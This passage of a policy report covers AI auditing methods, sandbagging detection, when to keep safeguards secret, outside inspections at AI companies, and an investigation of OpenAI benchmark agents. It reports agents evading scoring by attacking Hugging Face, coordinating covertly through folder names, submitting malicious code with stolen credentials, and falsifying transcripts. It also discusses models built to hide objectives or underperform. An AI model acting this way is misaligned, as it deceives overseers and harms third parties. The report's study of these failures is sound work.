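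*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and as less risky than deeper access. It also argues that a system's answers to an auditor's queries faithfully show how it would behave in practice. That is true only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which an inspector worried about autonomous risk cannot assume.

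### Finding a concealed aim

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting errors in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. This aim produced dozens of odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, put chocolate into every recipe and asked for tips. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built a replica by training a model on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then training it not to disclose what it was doing.

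Three of the four human teams found the aim, but their success could reflect skill as well as access, and no team can replay the game once it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. An agent with chat, a search tool for the training data and tools for reading the model's internals won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the internal tools and the data search were key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the rates may be unrepresentative.

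Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without the training data. Their tool starts from two copies of the model. One turns activations, the numbers inside the model at a given point in a text, into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards a close match, measured as

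1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (average squared distance of the real numbers from their mean)

The tools in the paper score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Agents that could read the descriptions found the root of the planted aim more often than agents without them, even when they had no access to the training data.

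The descriptions can get details wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, but also found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

With this method, the auditor no longer needs the developer's secret data, but somebody has to train copies of the model, which requires the weights, also a secret. If the developer trains the copies, the auditor has to trust a translator that the developer built.

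### When looking inside did not help

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to show one of 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models, and trained all of them not to admit what they did. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. One correct guess counted as success, which is a generous standard.

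With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many fragments of plain text, which the target continued outside its usual role as an assistant. When the auditor had to write the fragments itself, the gain disappeared, largely because it didn't try to write any in two-thirds of runs.

Tools that read or altered activations were less useful. On one group of easier models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One tool, meant to push the target towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%, because the altered model often produced confessions to faults it didn't have and the auditor investigated them.

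Even where internal access helped, black-box tools sometimes worked better. One group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. Chat alone exposed it in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label, raised the count to 8, while two of the black-box tools reached 15. These tools need more control over the model's input than a chat window gives, but they don't expose its weights.

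Shenoy and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a small add-on that made the copies describe their own behaviour. In their run of AuditBench, an auditor with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals.

The add-on works less well on behaviour that was already in the model before the researchers made copies. The share of answers that described the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% for one AuditBench behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another. An inspector examining a developer's finished model would usually face this harder case. With the add-on, the replica of Marks and colleagues' model described 16 of its 52 habits, but never the aim behind them.

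Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Pando* for the weak performance of internal tools. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some models also learned to explain their decisions honestly, some learned to explain them falsely, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

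| What the auditor had | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also the best gradient tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Gradient tools estimate how much each fact affects the answer. Most of the other tools mainly showed which facts the model had registered, whether or not it used them. Zhong and colleagues also prove that an internal tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows. Such a tool can add little when the model's explanation is honest and more when it is misleading, so internal access is most useful when the auditor has reason to distrust what the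 model writes.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tools that read a model's internals recovered a secret better than plain questioning did, but worse than black-box attacks. Internal tools can fail when a model refuses a direct question without using the secret in its calculations, because its activations then do not contain the secret.

### Finding a hidden ability

Fine-tuning was most valuable against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two models that underperformed under certain conditions and three honest ones with distracting quirks. A blue team of three or four people had to tell the two kinds apart.

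The blue team spent 160 person-hours working with prompts, transcripts and probes that look for signs of deception in activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and classified all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes did better than questioning, but the quirks caused false alarms. After 80 more hours in which it could also train the models, the team got two right, the same score it would have earned by calling every model a sandbagger.

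The training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been holding back. But an inspector who wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because measuring the model after brief training shows its ability whether or not it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. The tasks also had clear correct answers, which many tests of autonomous behaviour lack.

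Outside testers often lack the time for such work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that one tester got four business days with an OpenAI model.

These experiments support Casper and colleagues' claim that questioning a model is not enough to audit it. Even the best black-box tool on AuditBench failed in 42% of runs, and questioning worked poorly on models built to deceive the questioner. The experiments give weaker support to the idea that looking inside the model is the best remedy. Fine-tuning helped more reliably than looking inside, and checking training data can reveal what questioning misses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits rarely exposed a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured, while an AI checking the training data flagged planted examples.

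Real auditors did worse with more access, although an ideal auditor would have avoided this by ignoring unhelpful evidence. Deep access may therefore add little to an inspection agreement that doesn't also provide time and skilled staff.

### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training could be more diffuse.

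Planting can also damage a model in ways that make auditing harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their written reasoning scored only 46.7% as natural as the original model's. Some could answer only "yes" or "no" when asked to explain themselves, which makes it harder to audit them by questioning. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a gentler method. Where general abilities recovered most, one internal tool also became better at revealing the hidden rule. That tool's poor results may therefore be partly due to damage in the test models. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often an audit would catch a real fault.

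Evidence on natural faults is mostly anecdotal. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not. Because they used the activations to form the suspicion and the training data to confirm it, an auditor with access to only one of the two would have had a harder time.

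Evidence from human auditors is also limited. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models across a trial and the final game, too few for reliable error rates. Experiments with AI auditors are easy to repeat, but these auditors lose track of long investigations in ways people would not. Their results can also depend on background material, which *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested by giving automated auditors resources such as a codebase. None of the experiments described here let auditors interview a developer's staff, so the value of the access in the last row of the access table remains unmeasured.

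### Deep access without handing over the weights

The developer's computers can read activations, calculate gradients or fine-tune a copy of the model and send back only the results, so none of these methods requires the auditor to take the weights away. Charnock and colleagues describe such remote interfaces, with accounts that expire, permissions limited to what each person needs, and a log of every operation. For sensitive documents, they suggest a guarded reading room on the developer's premises. Secure enclaves could hide more, but they are still inefficient for large computations and require all parties to be online at once.

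Test results can leak secrets. An outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Activations and gradients reveal more, and could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct the weights. An interface could limit how much of this data leaves the developer's site, but the best tool for examining model internals in Pando depends on gradients. Running the whole analysis on site and releasing only its conclusion would be safer. Training data is harder to protect, because an auditor has to read some of it to understand what went wrong. Letting the auditor run controlled searches would expose less than providing a full copy.

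A developer that runs the interface could connect it to a better-behaved model than the one being audited, so the auditor too would need a safeguard, something like the matching hashes described in the previous section.

Charnock and colleagues draw on safeguards from other industries and judge that developers can probably manage the security risks. This is plausible when the auditor is a vetted assessor under contract, but much less so when it is a hostile state, which could try to extract the model by sending an interface a long series of questions. The experiments measured what auditors found, but not what they could have stolen. A game that scored both would estimate how much cheating an inspection detects and how much it leaks, the two quantities that decide whether a deal is possible in Coe and Vaynman's model.

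## Whether secrecy protects safeguards and safety tests

The damage from leaking a safeguard's design depends on whether the safeguard still works once attackers know its design. Security experts debated this long before AI and reached opposite conclusions for codes and fortresses.

### Codes, pits and cameras

Cryptographers design ciphers on the assumption that the method will leak. In the nineteenth century Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a cipher cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and Claude Shannon later put the rule more briefly: "The enemy knows the system." According to the wiki page *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, security should depend only on the key, which users can change. Hiding the method from a determined enemy may be impossible in the long run.

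Armies, on the other hand, do not publish maps of their booby traps. Peter Swire, a law professor, explained in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) how both groups could be right by comparing a covered pit with a hidden camera. An intruder who falls into the pit, or sees a companion fall, knows where it is next time, so secrecy helps little after the first attack. A camera can film many intruders without any of them learning where it is. Most software defences are like the pit, because attackers can probe a firewall repeatedly and tell each other what they find. A defender can regain some surprise by moving the pits between attacks.

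Swire later built this into a model for comparing how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it. Disclosing a military defence mostly helps attackers, since an army can already reach its own side privately and order it to act. Disclosure is more useful when a defence has many scattered users whom nobody can warn privately or order to act. Swire also expected monopolies and government agencies to hide more than was good for security, because they face no pressure from competitors.

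### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies similar questions to AI research. A publication helps attackers only if they would not have found the knowledge anyway and can use it. It therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two conditions, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be spread.

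Software flaws do well on this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks do badly because they are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

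Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. This applies less to safeguards, which are technical systems that their owners can change. Publishing a safeguard also has the benefit of letting other developers, including the most careless, copy it.

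### Cheap attacks on shared weaknesses

Flaws in AI safeguards are still more dangerous to reveal than flaws in ordinary software. A developer can change a filter on its own servers, but a weakness that comes from a model's training has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining takes time and may only partly remove the weakness. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them. Every copy of a model also shares its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one agent will probably work on thousands.

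Yet such flaws are also hard to keep secret when attackers can easily probe for them. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once without knowing anything about the design. Developers can make this harder by closing suspicious accounts, but a determined attacker can open others.

Swire's comparison helps distinguish safeguards whose workings attackers learn quickly from those whose workings stay secret. A filter that refuses a request resembles the pit, because the attacker sees the refusal and can try another wording. A monitor that quietly alerts staff resembles the camera, and its blind spots can stay hidden through many attacks. With autonomous risk, however, the attacker may be an AI agent working inside the company. If that agent can read the monitor's code in the company's files, the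 developer gains little protection against it by withholding the monitor's design from inspectors.

There are more arguments about how much attackers gain from knowing about a safeguard than measurements of it. Shevlane and Dafoe report one measurement from 2019. University of Washington researchers had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect such articles. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder for it to recognise. The detector recovered after they trained it on many of the new articles.

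This result supports keeping a working detector out of attackers' hands, but it is weak evidence about the effects of publishing a description of one. The advantage came from running the detector freely, which someone who has only read about it cannot do. The result also covers only one early text detector, while modern safeguards combine several layers. A better test would have two equally skilled teams attack the same safeguard, show only one of them the design, and compare how often they got past it.

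### Giving defenders a head start

Software researchers usually balance secrecy and publication by waiting to publish. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after about 90 days, which gives the maker time to write a patch. This works only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime, and AI models that find flaws with little effort make it more likely that they will.

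Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, therefore ask when a laboratory should release such a model. The laboratory can give it to everyone at once, to nobody, or to defenders first. An attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender must find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine more weeks to install. Each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model, so a step with success probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average.

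For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the paper puts the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 and of writing an exploit at 0.26. An attacker who has the model therefore needs, on average, 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to find and exploit a single flaw. The same calculation gives these averages per flaw for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and for defenders.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
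|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Releasing the better AI model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, while giving it only to defenders puts them ahead. In the full model, with two flaws and a penalty for delay, the laboratory does best by giving defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. The frequency of attacks is then 0.27 per round, compared with 0.34 under immediate public release. Anthropic similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, which Mozilla used to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

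The 168-day window is much less certain than the case for giving defenders access first. Landolt and colleagues obtained the success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They had no data on how much a laboratory loses by delaying, so they tried a range of values and chose one. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 84 days. But when they varied the success rates within the range of the panel's disagreement, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. They also assumed that no attacker gains access during the window, which becomes harder to ensure as the list of trusted partners grows.

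A head start helps only if defenders can finish a repair before it ends. If nobody knows how to fix a flaw in an AI safeguard, 168 days of secrecy would leave everyone as exposed as before, unless the developer used the time to restrict the model.

### When knowing more makes the defender worse off

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) studies an AI that advises the public and cannot tell attackers from defenders. The paper proves that in almost all games where one side's gain is the other's loss, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's with fairly easy mathematics. An AI that always gives defenders enough to find their best strategy therefore gives attackers enough to find theirs. The result does not apply if the AI can check who is asking, which is one argument for showing sensitive details to vetted inspectors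 instead of publishing them.

Even private advice can backfire when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In one of the paper's games, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and the defender can guess which one or decline to guess. At the same time, the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

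| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, the defender has an even chance of losing 10 if she guesses, so she declines. The attacker's best reply is R, which gives her 3. Now suppose an AI knows the state and can tell her privately. Guessing correctly gives her one more than declining, whatever the attacker does, so the AI always tells her and she always guesses. The attacker cannot hear the message but knows that the AI exists. He expects a correct guess and switches to L, which leaves her with 2. She would be better off if she could convince him that she had no adviser.

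Another of their games more closely resembles a developer's decision about publishing safety results. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI that wants to help her can publish proof of which type she is.

| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
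| Stays away | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away. He chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. But when the defender is strong, the AI will publish the proof, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3. If no proof appears, the attacker now infers that she is weak and launches a major attack, and her payoff is −10. Her average payoff therefore falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

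Developers with good test results could start the same process by publishing them, since readers would then take a rival's silence as a sign of bad results. Secrecy would protect the weak only if everyone could commit to it. But the same payoffs give the opposite result when fewer than a quarter of defenders are strong. An uninformed attacker then launches major attacks on everyone, so proof of strength spares the strong from these attacks and leaves the weak no worse off. Mattsson and colleagues chose these numbers to prove that such games exist, not to describe AI companies. The defender in their game also cannot become stronger, whereas a developer embarrassed by a bad result can improve its safeguards.

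Another example favours publishing selectively. Suppose there are four equally likely states. If both sides know the state, the defender is certain to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. Revealing all four or none gives the defender an average payoff of 1/2, while revealing only the two that help her raises it to 3/4. In practice, it is difficult to know which facts help the defender when revealed.

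### Secret tests and public tests

The case for keeping a safety test secret rests mainly on keeping its results valid, rather than on stopping attackers. Once a test's questions are public, they can enter the training data of later models, and a good score may then reflect only memorised answers. A model trained on descriptions of a test of autonomous behaviour might also recognise the test and behave better than in ordinary use.

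Secret tests have the opposite weakness, because outsiders cannot find the mistakes in them. An outside expert with access to the test environments behind Anthropic's break-ins might have noticed the open internet connections before they did any damage. A secret test could also be too easy or score answers wrongly, and its users would keep trusting it. Public tests are also useful to people other than their makers. Landolt and colleagues, for example, based their estimates on several public benchmarks of hacking and software repair.

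A tester can avoid the worst problems of both secrecy and openness by publishing the method, the scoring rules and some sample questions, and letting only a second assessor check the rest. Publishing a hash of the hidden questions would let anyone confirm later that the tester had not changed them. Hidden questions become less secret with use, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see every question the model receives, unless the test takes place in an enclave that hides them. Testers therefore need a supply of new questions, much as Swire's defender needs new pits, and they can publish the old ones in full when they retire them.

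### Two discoveries about codes

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with several sensitive findings about cryptography. On 16 November Anthropic gave some outside experts its models' results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. It published them on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. The main result was a quantum attack that exploits the algebraic structure of codes such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards. At the sizes in use, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is vastly more computation than older methods that are already impractical.

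The reviewers advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, but expected the attack to improve. Publication let other cryptographers start studying how it might improve, without giving attackers a method they could use. The group also asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. Failed attacks are valuable evidence about a defence, and reporting them usually reveals little that would help an attacker.

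The two-week confidential review went less smoothly outside the group. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), speculation spread after an Anthropic engineer linked to the group's website the day before publication. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an early copy, reassured cryptocurrency owners himself. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". An early official statement that no working system was in danger would have revealed almost nothing about the method.

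Governments withheld nearly everything about a different set of discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December that AI companies had told American agencies about discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to upgrade faster. The next day a British official confirmed that at least one discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Some defenders know more, including Cloudflare, which runs much internet infrastructure. Its head said the company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details (La Nación, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

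It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because the lattice attack threatens no working system, while the other discoveries might, and defenders can install newer codes in response. Telling infrastructure companies first is close to what Landolt and colleagues recommend. But outsiders cannot check whether the threat is as limited as the agencies say, and some readers found the warnings contradictory. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* contrasts the calm joint statement with the NSA's reference to a "significant threat".

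The greater problem is that secrecy would have to last for years to cover the whole transition, because the American government has given its agencies deadlines between 2030 and 2035 to change their encryption. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that those agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to acquire similar AI capabilities. Thieves could also steal the methods from the laboratories. Upgrading does not protect encrypted data that spies have already copied, which stays safe only until they learn how to decrypt it.

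### What to withhold, and for how long

These arguments give different answers for different parts of a safeguard or test.

| Detail | When secrecy stops helping | What a developer or tester can publish meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and random choices of what to check | When the owner replaces them | The rules for choosing and replacing them |
| Blind spots of a silent monitor | When attackers can run a copy or read its code | The share of staged attacks it misses |
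| Design of a filter that visibly refuses requests | After enough probing, which may be soon | The general design and the failure rate |
| A flaw that the developer can repair | When the repair is in place, or others are likely to have found the flaw | How serious the flaw is and when details will follow |
| Questions in a test still in use | When the tester retires them | The method, scores, samples and a hash of the rest |

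A flaw with no known repair fits none of these rows, because there is no patch to wait for before disclosing it. The developer may have to restrict or withdraw the model, and an inspector needs to know about the flaw to judge whether the developer has done enough. An assessor who redacts such a flaw from a report should set a date for reconsidering the redaction, because temporary secrecy could otherwise easily become permanent.

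A safeguard's failure rate is the most useful figure to publish, although attackers can use it to find the easiest developer to target. They could estimate the rate for a public filter themselves by probing it, but they couldn't do this for an internal monitor. A developer with a very weak monitor therefore has a good case for showing the figure only to inspectors until the monitor improves. In either case, the figure means little without the test conditions, including how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and how long they had.

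The testers should also know the design, so that the rate they measure will still hold if the design leaks. Comparing it with the rate for equally skilled testers who have not seen the design would show how much of the protection comes from secrecy. If the two rates were nearly equal, the developer would have little security reason to hide the design from an inspector.

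## Inspections inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Since October 2025, outsiders have examined internal documents, unreleased models and transcripts at several AI companies. They have published accounts of what they saw and what they had to leave out. The companies took part voluntarily and had some control over what the outsiders could see and publish.

METR carried out most of the inspections described here. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it free access to their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. Although METR doesn't need the companies' money, it still depends on their cooperation to carry out inspections.

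### Reviewing a developer's own argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and asks METR to criticise them. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received the full text of a report on sabotage by Anthropic's models and a draft critique by one of the company's own teams. It also sent written questions and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The internal critiques were especially useful because they showed METR where Anthropic's own staff thought the argument was weak.

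METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a misleading framing. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

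METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. A regulator needs to know both that METR agreed with the conclusion and that Anthropic's argument for it was weak, because the next model could come with an equally weak argument and a wrong conclusion.

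In a review like this, the developer chooses the argument and the reviewer responds to it, so a danger the developer never thought of may not come up.

### Four companies and a questionnaire

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR built its own argument about rogue deployments and asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the facts it needed. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also answered questions about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving.

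METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the results of a separate exercise at Anthropic. In that exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Participants saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it, whereas earlier agreements required METR to submit some reports for approval. The assessment covered companies over a period of time instead of testing one model before its release. This approach suits a danger that can arise when companies use models internally.

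METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones, though it did not estimate how likely this was. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Any company could leave the exercise without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its information. In the disclosure game described earlier, an attacker treats missing proof as a sign of weakness. Readers of METR's report can't make that inference, because they don't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. This probably makes it easier for a company that fears a bad result to take part. But the public then learns very little from the participants' results about companies that do not appear in the report.

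METR also mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process at METR, described other drawbacks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. METR had to decide how it would argue about risk before seeing the evidence. Each question then had to be obviously connected to misalignment risk. METR could ask whether any models used designs that let them think in something other than readable English, and all four companies said no. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed problems nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

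Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had provided. Once the redactions were final and the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many new considerations. The employee who tested Anthropic's monitors could not tell his manager how the work was going.

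Confidentiality therefore made the analysis worse as well as the publication shorter. A smaller group keeps secrets better but has fewer people to notice its mistakes. Cotra would like companies to make nearly all their research public. A much smaller step would be to let a second group of experts, under the same confidentiality rules, question METR's reasoning before METR reaches a conclusion.

### The Hugging Face investigation

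In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. But an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks in the benchmark, ExploitGym, were impossible, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they were all downloading software through the same internal repository, where each could see traces of the others' requests. They then communicated by creating folders there and using the folder names as messages.

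About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task.

This happened about four months after the period the Frontier Risk Report covers. The agents cooperated for days in ways OpenAI had not authorised, but it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them itself.

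OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies loss of control, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees, including Cotra, and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but spent six there, over three visits, because the material they first received was incomplete.

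| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate | How agents reasoned about ethics, and what kinds of messages they sent |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | The order of events, how large projects worked, and that agents had falsified some records |

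The investigators could measure the gap because they had two records of the same events, the agents' transcripts and a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and also found that most of the activity was missing. After the third visit, the team traced 93 messages in a new sample of 100 to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a particular agent.

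The larger collection changed the findings. Agents had believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". It took the investigators until their third visit to learn that these techniques had worked. They eventually found clear evidence of them in 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

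OpenAI had chosen the earlier 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. A random selection of that size from the final collection would have included about 21 transcripts with such falsifications. Either the search missed most of the falsified transcripts, or the investigators did not yet have the time and tools to recognise them. Inspectors who draw the sample themselves can rule out the first explanation, which is why the schemes for checking training runs let inspectors choose the segments.

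Falsified transcripts are a serious problem for inspection because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did. All the cases the team found were small and obvious tests. More skilful tampering might have left no trace, though the investigators would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

Another weakness was the team's reliance on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for this work. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description.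 The first reading agent did not plainly call the change malicious. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the reading agents, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

Under the agreed scope, the team could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI also set the dates, which excluded earlier message boards that agents had been using in training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) summarises METR's view that investigators should be able to run every model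 involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the team spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually got nearly complete transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

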